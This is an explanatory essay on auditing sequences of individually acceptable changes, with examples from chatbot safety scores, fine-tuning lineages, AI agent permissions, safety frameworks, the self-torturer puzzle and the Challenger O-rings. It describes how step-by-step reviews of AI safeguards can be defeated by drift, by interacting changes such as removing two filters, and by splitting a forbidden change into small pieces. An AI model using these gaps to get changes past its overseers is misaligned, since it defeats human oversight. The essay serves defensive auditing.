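# Auditing sequences of small changes that are each acceptable on their own

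## How approved changes add up to an unapproved result

Organisations that run complicated systems generally keep changing them in small steps after first approving them. A reviewer checks each step before it takes effect, usually by asking whether the new version is acceptably close to the current one. A long run of such approvals can produce a system that nobody would have approved at the outset. Auditing a sequence of changes means checking for that outcome by judging the changes together as well as one at a time.

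The problem can arise through simple addition. Suppose a company's chatbot scores 90 on a safety test because it refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests. The company updates it every month. Since the updates bring improvements that customers want, and test scores vary a little anyway, reviewers accept any update that lowers the score by no more than 3 points. If each of the next ten updates lowers it by exactly 3, the reviewers will accept them all and the score will fall to 60.

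| Update | Score before | Score after | Loss the reviewers see | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 87 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 87 | 84 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 78 | 75 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 63 | 60 | 3 | 30 |

The reviewers approve all ten updates, correctly applying their rule each time. Together, the updates lower the chatbot's score from 90 to 60, and it now complies with 40 of every 100 harmful requests, up from 10. If someone had proposed this change as a single update in the first month, the same reviewers would have rejected it because the loss is ten times their limit.

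These reviewers practise *step review*, judging each proposed change only against the state just before it. The *margin* is the largest worsening they will accept in a single review, here 3 points. The *trajectory* is the whole series of states from the starting point to the present, here 90, 87, 84 and so on down to 60. A *baseline* is a fixed point of comparison for later states, either an earlier state, such as the original chatbot, or a fixed standard, such as "never below 85". *Drift* is change that builds up in one direction over many steps. A *trajectory audit* is a review of the whole series, regardless of the verdict on each step.

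In symbols, if S_t is the score after t updates and m is the margin, step review enforces

S_t ≥ S_{t−1} − m.

After n updates, all that this guarantees about the original score is

S_n ≥ S_0 − n·m.

With a margin of 3, the guaranteed floor is 60 after ten updates and 30 after twenty. The rule doesn't limit the number of updates.

The floor is a worst case. The rule permits losses but doesn't cause them, and some updates will raise the score, so whether real systems drift this way has to be measured. The final state is not necessarily a mistake either. The company might knowingly accept a score of 60 if the ten updates made the chatbot much more useful, but in the example nobody ever made that decision.

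### Three settings where this happens

The first setting is the repeated retraining of AI models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on text. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a job, such as answering medical questions. Developers often do this with low-rank adapters, a technique that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. They freeze the original weights and train only a pair of small matrices, whose product they add to a much larger matrix in the model. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a pair of rank 16 holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

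At that price, people fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced such lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. One IBM model, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations, counting fine-tunes, adapters and compressed copies. A developer in the last generation who checks a new model only against its immediate parent is doing a step review, several generations removed from IBM's original. Laufer and colleagues also found drift in licences and documentation, rather than in safety. Licences become more permissive down the lineages, sometimes departing from the upstream model's terms, and documentation gets shorter. An auditor reconstructing a trajectory would therefore tend to find less documentation for later models.

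Researchers commonly measure the safety of such models by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests a model complies with. For the chatbot above, it rose from 10% to 40%. Fine-tuning can raise this rate even when the training examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows increases in two open models after training on mathematics problems, sentence classification and computer code. Safety losses can also accumulate over several rounds. In *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), a combined safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three consecutive fine-tunes.

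Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things, such as a rate based on the attacker's best of many tries and a rate based on a single try. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For a comparison to be valid, they say, the underlying quantities must be worth comparing and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Both conditions are harder to meet over a long series of updates. Suppose the company switches to a new test at the sixth update and runs it on the fifth and sixth versions. The review of that update is sound, but the company can no longer tell how much the sixth version differs from the original unless it has kept the original chatbot and runs the new test on that too.

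Permissions raise the same problem for AI agents. An *AI agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages and running programs. A *permission grant* is a standing authorisation to take some kind of action. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the principle as "No grant, no effect." *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes an example of a narrow grant, read-only access to certain rows of a table, and also proposes default standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks. Owners have a steady reason to grant more, because narrow permissions lead to more approval requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes the trade-off between these requests and broad permissions, which expose authority the agent does not need. *Always-On Agents*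 (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

Permissions that are acceptable separately can create a new risk when one agent holds them together. For example, an agent that can both read customer records and send email outside the company can leak the records. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that each permission in a chain may look innocuous while the resulting configuration carries a risk that reviewing permissions one at a time does not capture. Some of that risk is indirect, since an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

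The third setting is a written policy. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. A typical provision names a capability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and commits the company to stronger security or tighter limits on use once a model has it. Companies amend these documents as they learn, and each amendment is a step. For example, a first version might promise outside testing before every release. A second promises it only before major releases, because testing trivial updates wastes the testers' time. A third lets the company decide which releases are major, because the old definition fitted badly. Each edit has a decent reason, but together they make outside testing optional. A reader who compares the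 third version only with the second, and not with the first, will see just a change of definition. Policies have no numerical scores to compare, so an auditor has to read each edit and judge which way it moved the commitment and by how much.

### Kahn's railway

The general idea is older than any of these systems. The economist Alfred Kahn of Cornell University described it in a 1966 essay, *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, using a railway as his example. In the 1950s the passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all seasons and weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when conditions allowed. The line did not earn enough to continue, and the railway closed it in May 1959, according to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), a short retelling with extracts from the essay. Commuters expressed dismay, though their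 own travel choices had caused the closure.

Kahn traced the outcome to a mismatch between the sizes of the decisions. Travellers chose one trip at a time, and no single choice could close the line. The railway had to decide whether to keep the whole service, based on total ticket sales. Kahn wrote that if a hundred consumers each choose some option and the market changes greatly as a result, it does not follow that "those same consumers would have voted for that outcome" if asked. Each person who drove on a fine day also assumed that the train would still be there in the snow. To find out what residents really wanted, Kahn proposed asking how much each would have pledged per year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service running, and comparing that with what they actually spent on it. The question presents the whole outcome as a single choice, and a trajectory audit does much the same for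 a series of updates.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applied the idea to land and water. Between 1950 and 1970, the conversion of hundreds of small tracts destroyed almost half of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts. Nobody planned the total, and in such cases, Odum wrote, "the central question is never addressed directly". Odum thought the public would probably have voted to keep the marshes, which is plausible, though the essay offers no survey to support it. The remedy Odum considered was to strengthen higher-level agencies, but Odum was not hopeful because these agencies often leave decisions to lower levels by default.

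In Ithaca, nobody had the job of approving car trips, and nobody could have refused one for the sake of the train. The company with the chatbot is better placed because its reviewers see every update and can reject any of them. They already have the authority they need and only have to ask a further question. The lineages on Hugging Face look more like Ithaca, because separate developers take the steps for their own purposes and no one is in charge of the whole sequence.

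### Two problems that look similar

People easily confuse accumulation with a single bad change that slipped through. An update might lower the score by 25 points on a kind of request that the safety test does not cover, and the reviewers would approve it without knowing. Wider tests or a more careful reader could catch that change. Better tests would not help in the chatbot example, because every loss was correctly measured at 3 points. One way to tell the two apart is to undo each change on its own. If reversing one update restores most of the lost score, the reviewers missed a bad change. If reversing any one of them restores about 3 points, the loss is spread over the series. The check works less well for permissions, because revoking either the access to customer records or the right to send outside email would stop the leak, even though neither grant was a mistake on its own.

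Someone who wants a change that the rules forbid may deliberately split it into pieces small enough to pass, as a buyer might divide one large purchase into several invoices below the amount that requires a manager's signature. Accumulation doesn't require such a plan, and everyone in the chatbot example acts in good faith. But the changes add up the same way in both cases, so an audit of the total can catch deliberate splitting too.

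### Methods that judge the whole series

Five methods assess the whole series of changes, and medicine, privacy, nuclear safety and environmental law have detailed rules for some of them. *Baseline anchoring* compares every new state with the baseline as well as, or instead of, the previous state. With the margin of 3 points counted from the original 90, the second update would have failed. A *cumulative budget* limits the total worsening or risk permitted and counts every step towards that limit, so a budget of 10 points would have allowed three of the updates and stopped the fourth. A *ratchet rule* lets a standard tighten freely but forbids loosening it or puts loosening to a stricter test: the reviewers might cut their margin from 3 points to 2 on their own, but need a board vote to raise it to 4. *Drift detection* looks for small changes in the same direction. Ten losses in a row would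 stand out, since a score that was equally likely to rise or fall each time would produce such a run about once in a thousand. A *full review* is a fresh assessment of the entire system, on a schedule or after an alarm, after which the reviewers may set a new baseline. These resets need watching, because a company that resets its baseline after every full review has started a new series of larger, less frequent steps.

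## Why acceptable steps do not guarantee an acceptable whole

Someone defending step review would probably argue like this:

1. Each verdict is correct. When the reviewers pass a change, the new state really is acceptable compared with the one before it.
2. Acceptability carries over. If the move from A to B is acceptable and so is the move from B to C, the move from A to C is acceptable too.
3. Changes do not interact. Each does the same good or harm whatever other changes the system contains.
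4. The standard stays the same from the first review to the last.

Therefore the final state is acceptable compared with the original.

The argument is valid, so if the final state is bad, at least one premise is false. In the chatbot example, the false premise is that acceptability carries over. The other three hold, since the reviewers measured every loss correctly, the losses simply added up, and the margin stayed at 3 points. In a real series, any of the four premises can be false, and the remedy depends on which one is.

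### Acceptability does not carry over

"At least as safe as" is a *transitive* comparison, meaning that it carries over from step to step. If B is at least as safe as A, and C is at least as safe as B, then C is at least as safe as A. A comparison that allows a margin, such as "no more than 3 points worse", is transitive only when the margin is zero, because the total permitted loss grows by the margin with every step. With a 3-point margin, moves from 90 to 87 and from 87 to 84 both pass, but a move from 90 to 84 fails.

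A zero margin would prevent small permitted losses from adding up, but reviewers have reasons to allow some loss. If the company ran its safety test twice on the same chatbot, the second score would be lower than the first almost half the time, so a zero margin would reject almost half of the updates that change nothing. Reviewers may also trade a little safety for a more useful product, and a series of these trades can lead to a bad result even if they consider each one an improvement.

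The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes, after which the dial returns to its previous position. He then either leaves the dial alone or advances it by one setting and receives $10,000. He may never reverse an advance.

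Every week the man seems to have a good reason to advance, since he will feel no worse and be $10,000 richer. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are circular. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position in some way, for instance because they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

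The man can use the weekly trials to compare any setting with 0, so he doesn't lack information. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a variant in which he does, because he has amnesia. Each week he forgets his earlier choices, blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. Taking the money every time now looks sensible, although he ends up in the same agony. A reviewer whose paperwork shows only the current version and the proposed one is in much the same position. It would be more reasonable to blame the outcome on whoever designed the paperwork than on the reviewer.

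### Where the self-torturer should stop

Nearly everyone agrees that the man should advance a few times and then stop, but philosophers disagree about why. Their answers suggest different ways to choose a stopping point.

One answer is that some of his weekly verdicts are wrong. Arntzenius and McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are really the same to him in *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997). As Tenenbaum and Raffman explain the argument, he could try the settings many times in different orders and describe the pain each time. He might call one setting "slightly painful" on 96.3% of trials and the next on 96%, and "moderately painful" on the rest. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting. Eventually the extra pain will not be worth another $10,000, and he should stop there.

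Some simple algebra supports this answer. If V_t is the overall value of the state after t steps, then

V_n − V_0 = (V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_n − V_{n−1}).

If every step is a gain, every term on the right is positive, so the total is positive too. If the sequence ends badly, then, anyone who can put a consistent overall value on each state must conclude that at least one step was a mistake. On this view, the line has a correct position, and better measurement would help to find it.

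Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the case of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The thousandth cigarette is then exactly as worthwhile as the first, and the smoker cannot find a stopping point by measuring risk and pleasure. The standard theory of rational choice seems to permit only two policies, always smoking or never smoking, though smoking a few and then quitting looks reasonable. Software updates can have the same structure. If each carries an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, a hundred of them carry a 63% chance of at least one. Perhaps a hundred good updates are worth that risk, as a defender of the standard theory could argue, but reviewers who would reject the whole package at 63% cannot rely on judging each update separately to stop them from approving all hundred.

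Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no exact point of success, such as writing a good book or leading a relatively pain-free life. No particular hour at the desk is necessary for finishing the book, but an author who always finds something better to do will never finish it. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. The self-torturer may refuse the money at a point where advancing looks better, and he must do so at some point before the pain becomes unacceptable. Any acceptable stopping point will do, so he does nothing wrong if he planned to stop at 25 and actually stops at 26.

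This describes the chatbot's decline well, since there is no good answer to which update ruined it. But it seems too weak as guidance for an organisation. One person who will suffer the pain has a strong motive to stop in time, whereas ten reviewers acting in turn could each properly leave it to someone else to refuse.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, raises the related complaint that Tenenbaum and Raffman leave it unclear how the man should apply their principle to a particular decision. White thinks the man's mistake is to judge each setting "solely in relation to the shifting baseline of its immediate predecessor". White proposes that the man should advance only if doing so could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the start. This test applies even if he never made a plan, which matters because few companies write down in advance how much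 safety they are willing to give up.

To work out a reasonable plan, White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's rule of stopping at the highest setting that you prefer to every lower one. If neighbouring settings are too alike to rank, the man can use a coarser series, an idea from Quinn, and compare only settings 0, 50, 100 and so on, for example. If he prefers 300 to all the earlier settings in that series, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should stop at 300. The reviewers could likewise compare every fifth version of the chatbot, where the differences are large enough to see.

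### Drawing a line through a vague zone

For any such line, one can ask why it is there and not one step further on. The ancient *sorites* paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap, is an argument based on that question. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap. But if that is always true, someone who starts with 10,000 grains and removes them one at a time will still have a heap when five are left.

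Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the self-torturer faces the sorites paradox. The claim that one more setting can't make the difference is plausible for each setting but false as a general rule. Philosophers disagree about whether the boundary is exact but unknowable or indeterminate, though most on both sides reject the general rule.

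Elson illustrates the puzzle with a simplified model in which the money is worth 5 units per setting and the cost of the pain grows by about a third with each setting. Working through the formula gives these values:

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
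| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The best setting is 10. If the man asked only whether he was still better off than at 0, he would continue to 15, where nearly all the benefit is gone. Under Carlson's rule he stops at 10, because he compares each setting with every lower one. Stopping at 9 or 11 leaves him less than one unit worse off, so a slightly misplaced line makes little difference.

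People don't know their preferences this precisely, so in practice the peak is a blurred zone. Elson suggests picking some point inside it, because every point outside is clearly worse than some point within. Tenenbaum and Raffman reject Elson's theory of rational choice but give similar practical advice, so reviewers can choose a limit without settling the philosophical dispute. The chatbot's floor could just as well have been 84 instead of 85, but that is no reason to move it, since the same argument would then apply to 83.

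Sorites reasoning can also hinder repairs. Elson discusses an example from Richard Tuck in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a trail, before nightfall. No single stone seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so he keeps putting off the work. A company whose chatbot has fallen to 60 could use the same excuse to leave each of the ten updates in place.

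### Harmless changes that are dangerous together

So far the losses have added up, but sometimes the combined harm is much larger than the sum. Suppose a different chatbot will answer any request that reaches it, and the company relies on two filters, one for incoming requests and one for outgoing answers. Each filter independently misses 1 in 100 harmful requests, so only 1 in 10,000 succeeds.

One team proposes removing the incoming filter because it slows the chatbot down. In the same month, another team proposes removing the outgoing filter because it blocks some innocent answers. Each team tests its own change on the current version and finds that the attack success rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. Each increase is well within the margin of 3 percentage points. Adding the two increases predicts a rate of about 2% with both filters removed, but the actual rate is 100%.

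If H is the increase in harm and I is the interaction, the general formula is

H(A and B) = H(A) + H(B) + I(A, B).

Here each removal alone adds 0.99 points, and the interaction adds another 98.01. Interactions can also be favourable, so a sum of separate scores may be too high or too low.

Step review can catch this problem if reviewers test the complete system that would result. If the second team had tested its change with the first filter already removed, it would have seen the rate jump from 1% to 100%. Reviewers can miss the problem when changes proceed in parallel, or when they read a form that describes only the requested change, as they may do with an AI agent's permissions. Comparing each change separately with the original system doesn't help, because both teams did that and missed the problem.

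Reviewers also can't easily check every combination by hand. Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing the whole current system takes less work, but it reveals only the interactions that the test triggers.

### Small error rates multiply

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly pass a bad change 5% of the time. If they face twenty bad proposals and their errors are independent, the chance that they stop all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

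1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The chance that the reviewers accept at least one bad proposal passes one half at the fourteenth. To hold that chance to 5% across twenty bad proposals, they would need an error rate of about 0.26% per proposal, or 1 in 390. Statistical corrections for repeated testing make each test stricter for this reason.

The calculation counts only bad proposals. If one proposal in ten is bad, reviewers will see about 200 proposals before they have faced twenty bad ones. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all the errors came from one shared blind spot, there might be only a 5% chance that anything bad gets through, but then all twenty would. Where the errors come from random variation in test scores, resubmission raises the risk, because a developer who resubmits a rejected change gets another 5% chance each time.

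These mistakes also tend to last under step review, because once a bad change passes, it becomes part of the baseline against which reviewers compare the next proposal. Comparing a later state with the original would give them another chance to notice it.

### When one step leads to the next

The remaining premise is that the standard stays the same. Psychological evidence suggests that people's standards can shift with experience. An approval can also change the conditions under which people make the next decision. Slippery slope arguments are about this second possibility, and people often confuse them with the problem of accumulation.

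The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defines a slippery slope as a situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* also stresses that one step can make the next more probable without making it inevitable. Accumulation does not require one step to make the next more likely. The chatbot's sixth update might have arrived on schedule whether or not the reviewers had approved the fifth, and the score would still have fallen.

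Sometimes, though, one step does encourage the next, and Volokh describes several ways this can happen. The first step may make the second easier. A register of gun owners, for example, would make confiscation easier because the government would know which homes to search. Similarly, a company that has connected an AI agent to a mailbox to read messages has already done much of the work needed to let it send them.

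A decision can also change attitudes, because people treat a rule's existence as evidence that it is right. When Americans debated internet surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, most arguments on both sides assumed that the government could properly record the telephone numbers people dialled, which the Supreme Court had allowed 22 years earlier. Volokh expects the effect to be stronger on complicated subjects and where people trust the institution that made the decision. Safety reviews of AI systems would often meet both conditions.

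Decisions also create interested parties. Volokh suggests that if Congress legalised marijuana but banned advertising for it, the new industry would probably lobby against the ban. A sales team whose product depends on a loosened safeguard has a similar incentive to ask for further loosening. People may also credit a policy with a good result that had other causes, and then extend the policy. Reviewers could easily make this mistake if a company relaxes a safeguard and then has a year without incidents.

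Volokh uses the term "small change tolerance" for the mechanism closest to accumulation. Busy people ignore changes that seem too minor to be worth their time, so a series of small changes meets less resistance than one large change. Volokh quotes Aristotle's warning against the fallacy that "if each part is little, then the whole is little".

Most of this rests on hypothetical cases and legal history, and Volokh calls some of the proposals unproven conjectures. He finds only two of six possible routes from gun registration to confiscation fairly plausible. Anyone who predicts a slippery slope therefore has to show which mechanism will operate, but an auditor who suspects that small changes have added up can compare the current state with the original.

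The two problems also call for different responses. Fear of a slippery slope can lead people to block a good first step, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. One remedy is a firm legal limit, such as a constitutional right, which lets people accept a small restriction with less fear of a larger one. A fixed floor of 85 would similarly let the chatbot's reviewers approve a useful first update without worrying about the tenth.

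### When the baseline is out of date

A critic could accept all of this and still ask why later versions should be judged against the starting point. Perhaps the original chatbot scored 90 partly because it refused nurses' questions about drug overdoses, which the safety test wrongly counted as harmful. If the reviewers judged every update to be an improvement by their own values, the final version may be better than the first, and the old baseline may mostly reflect what the people who set it didn't know.

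This objection is sometimes right. If the reviewers judged each complete state accurately and on one consistent scale, and every step was a gain, then by the algebra above the final state is better than the first, and forcing the company back to its original chatbot would do harm.

But the self-torturer also regarded every step as an improvement. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that each advance satisfies the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he always ought to advance. The case against setting 1,000 doesn't depend on an outdated standard, because the man would pay $10 million to go back even with everything he knows by then. Comparing the first state directly with the last can distinguish his position from that of a company whose product had really improved, which his weekly verdicts alone could not do.

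White's rule doesn't apply to people who knew too little at the start to make a sensible plan, or when relevant circumstances have changed in ways they could not reasonably have foreseen. A company that discovers the nurses in its test data therefore has a good case for a new baseline. The case is weaker if the company knew from the first month that customers would prefer fewer refusals, because it could have decided then how much safety to give up for them.

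The reviewers should therefore compare the original and current versions, using today's knowledge, and decide whether they would approve the whole move as a single change. If they would, they can adopt the current version as the baseline and record their reasons. However, their present values may not be neutral, since ten approvals may have made a score of 60 seem normal to them. The company should also ask the same question of people who took no part in those approvals, and show them why the original reviewers valued a score of 90.

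## Why reviewers overlook gradual change

The chatbot's reviewers may have got used to its falling score, missed how far it had fallen, or noticed and kept quiet. Psychologists, sociologists and ecologists have each studied a version of this problem. The most direct experiment no longer has the support of one of its two authors, so better evidence now comes from accident histories and surveys of people living with slow decline.

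### The penny-jar experiments

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested whether people who check others' work accept cheating more readily when it grows slowly. Participants saw photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount, which was always about $10.

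Participants judged up to 16 photographs. In the abrupt condition, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates, all about 40% too high.

Each rise was only 4% of the jar's value, well within the 10% tolerance, but by the fourth round the estimate was outside that range. The participants also had a fixed standard, because the question was always about the jar, not the previous estimate.

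In the first experiment, approvers earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer checked one round in ten at random and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. Approving a $14 estimate they knew was that far off earned 56 cents against an expected fine of 50 cents, for an expected gain of only 6 cents. Gino and Bazerman wanted the payments to imitate the financial reason auditors have to please the clients they check.

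| Experiment | Participants | Approvers' pay | Approval after gradual rise | Approval after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of approved estimates, possible fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same as experiment 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | Same as experiment 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

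In the second experiment, participants stopped approving after round 12 and were paid to estimate the next four jars accurately themselves. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The slow rise had apparently shifted the gradual group's view of the jar a little, but not close to $14.

The third experiment added two indirect measures. Participants in the gradual condition decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average against 7.4. They also completed word fragments such as "CH_ _ _" with fewer words like "cheat". Gino and Bazerman took both results as signs that the ethical question had not come to mind. They proposed that people judge what comes next against what they accepted before, partly without being aware of it. They conceded that they could not tell whether participants had failed to notice the change or had noticed it without regarding it as unethical.

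### A failed replication

These results are no longer safe to rely on. In February 2025 Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report where their data came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". According to his entries, Gino helped collect the data for all four experiments, and he never had access to the raw data.

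Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after accusations of data fabrication, which she denies. A federal judge dismissed her claims against the university in November 2026 without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one claim. The papers at issue date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020 (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*), so the penny-jar paper is not among them.

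The paper also contains at least one numerical error. It reports 200 observations for the significance test in the second experiment, but 74 people judging two rounds each make 148 judgments. Entering the two percentages as counts out of 100 produces the published statistic. This could easily be an innocent slip, and the difference would still be statistically significant with the right number.

One failed replication doesn't prove the effect is absent, and some other studies have found that gradual change matters for people's own misconduct. Welsh and colleagues, whose four experiments appear in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, argue that people justify small indiscretions more readily than large ones. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which gradual change was among the factors that helped turn occasional cheating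 into continuous cheating. But reviewers judge someone else's conduct, and in *Why financial executives do bad things*, auditors who evaluated executives' reporting decisions did not react to whether a slippery slope had led up to those decisions. So the experimental evidence that reviewers go easier on gradual change is weak.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and under the original design hot gas should not have damaged either one.

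| Date | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring on the second shuttle flight | Engineers blamed the putty that shielded the rings, changed how workers applied it and kept flying |
| Early 1983 | The backup ring might not seal if the primary failed | NASA waived its requirement for a reliable backup |
| February 1984 | Erosion returned on the tenth flight | Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated a maximum depth of erosion, showed that a ring with slightly more damage still sealed, and judged the risk acceptable |
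| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, with the joint at about 53°F | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | Gas burned through a primary ring and damaged its backup | NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it flight after flight |
| January 1986 | The forecast overnight low was 22°F | Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and its managers overruled them |

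The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the pattern the *normalization of deviance*. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Its safe return then became evidence at the next review. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

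Vaughan argues that accepting the eroded O-rings seemed reasonable at the time. Vaughan's later account, *System Effects*, explains that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so the erosion did not stand out as it does in hindsight. The engineers also looked for causes and made repairs between flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the shuttle's repeated safe returns made those repairs seem to work.

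The safe flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Challenger's last launch was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If every flight had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%.

So 24 flights without a disaster could not rule out a risk that few people would have accepted. Only some of those flights had any erosion, so the record for damaged rings was even shorter. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next.

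Even the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch based their temperature limit on an earlier flight. They proposed 53°F because that was the temperature at the coldest launch they had data for, although gas had got past the primary O-rings on that flight too. By then nobody in the discussion was defending the original standard of no damage.

### Disputes over Vaughan's account

Official investigators placed more blame on managers. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident agreed that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint "as an acceptable flight risk", but it also found that NASA had played down the problem in briefings and reports. The people who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have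 launched if they had known. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

According to Psych Safety's summary of her book, Vaughan found instead that nobody broke the rules or knowingly risked lives. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, rejected this in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He argued that managers had used their power to override engineers, and that explaining the accident through culture hid this.

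Both accounts may be partly right, because they concern different people. Engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had years to get used to erosion, but the most senior officials had barely heard about it. The final teleconference fits Perrow's account better than the earlier reviews do, because the engineers objected that night.

Investigators found the same pattern after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. Pieces of foam insulation had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the accident report that made the comparison, so Columbia is a second case, but the report is not an independent endorsement of the theory.

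### Reviewers who inherit the baseline

NASA's engineers had seen the earlier flights, but reviewers who join later may know only how things are after the changes. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in a 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and takes those as normal. Pauly called this gradual lowering of the reference point *shifting baseline syndrome*.

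Pauly thought scientists should make more use of old anecdotes. One came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the waters between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s. He complained that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets. A scientist who started work after the tuna had gone might not think to count their disappearance as a loss.

Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues measured the effect in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). They interviewed 108 Mexican fishers from three generations, in a region where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. The oldest group named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers' best-ever daily catches of Gulf grouper were up to 25 times as large as those of young fishers. Few young fishers realised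 that large species had once been common.

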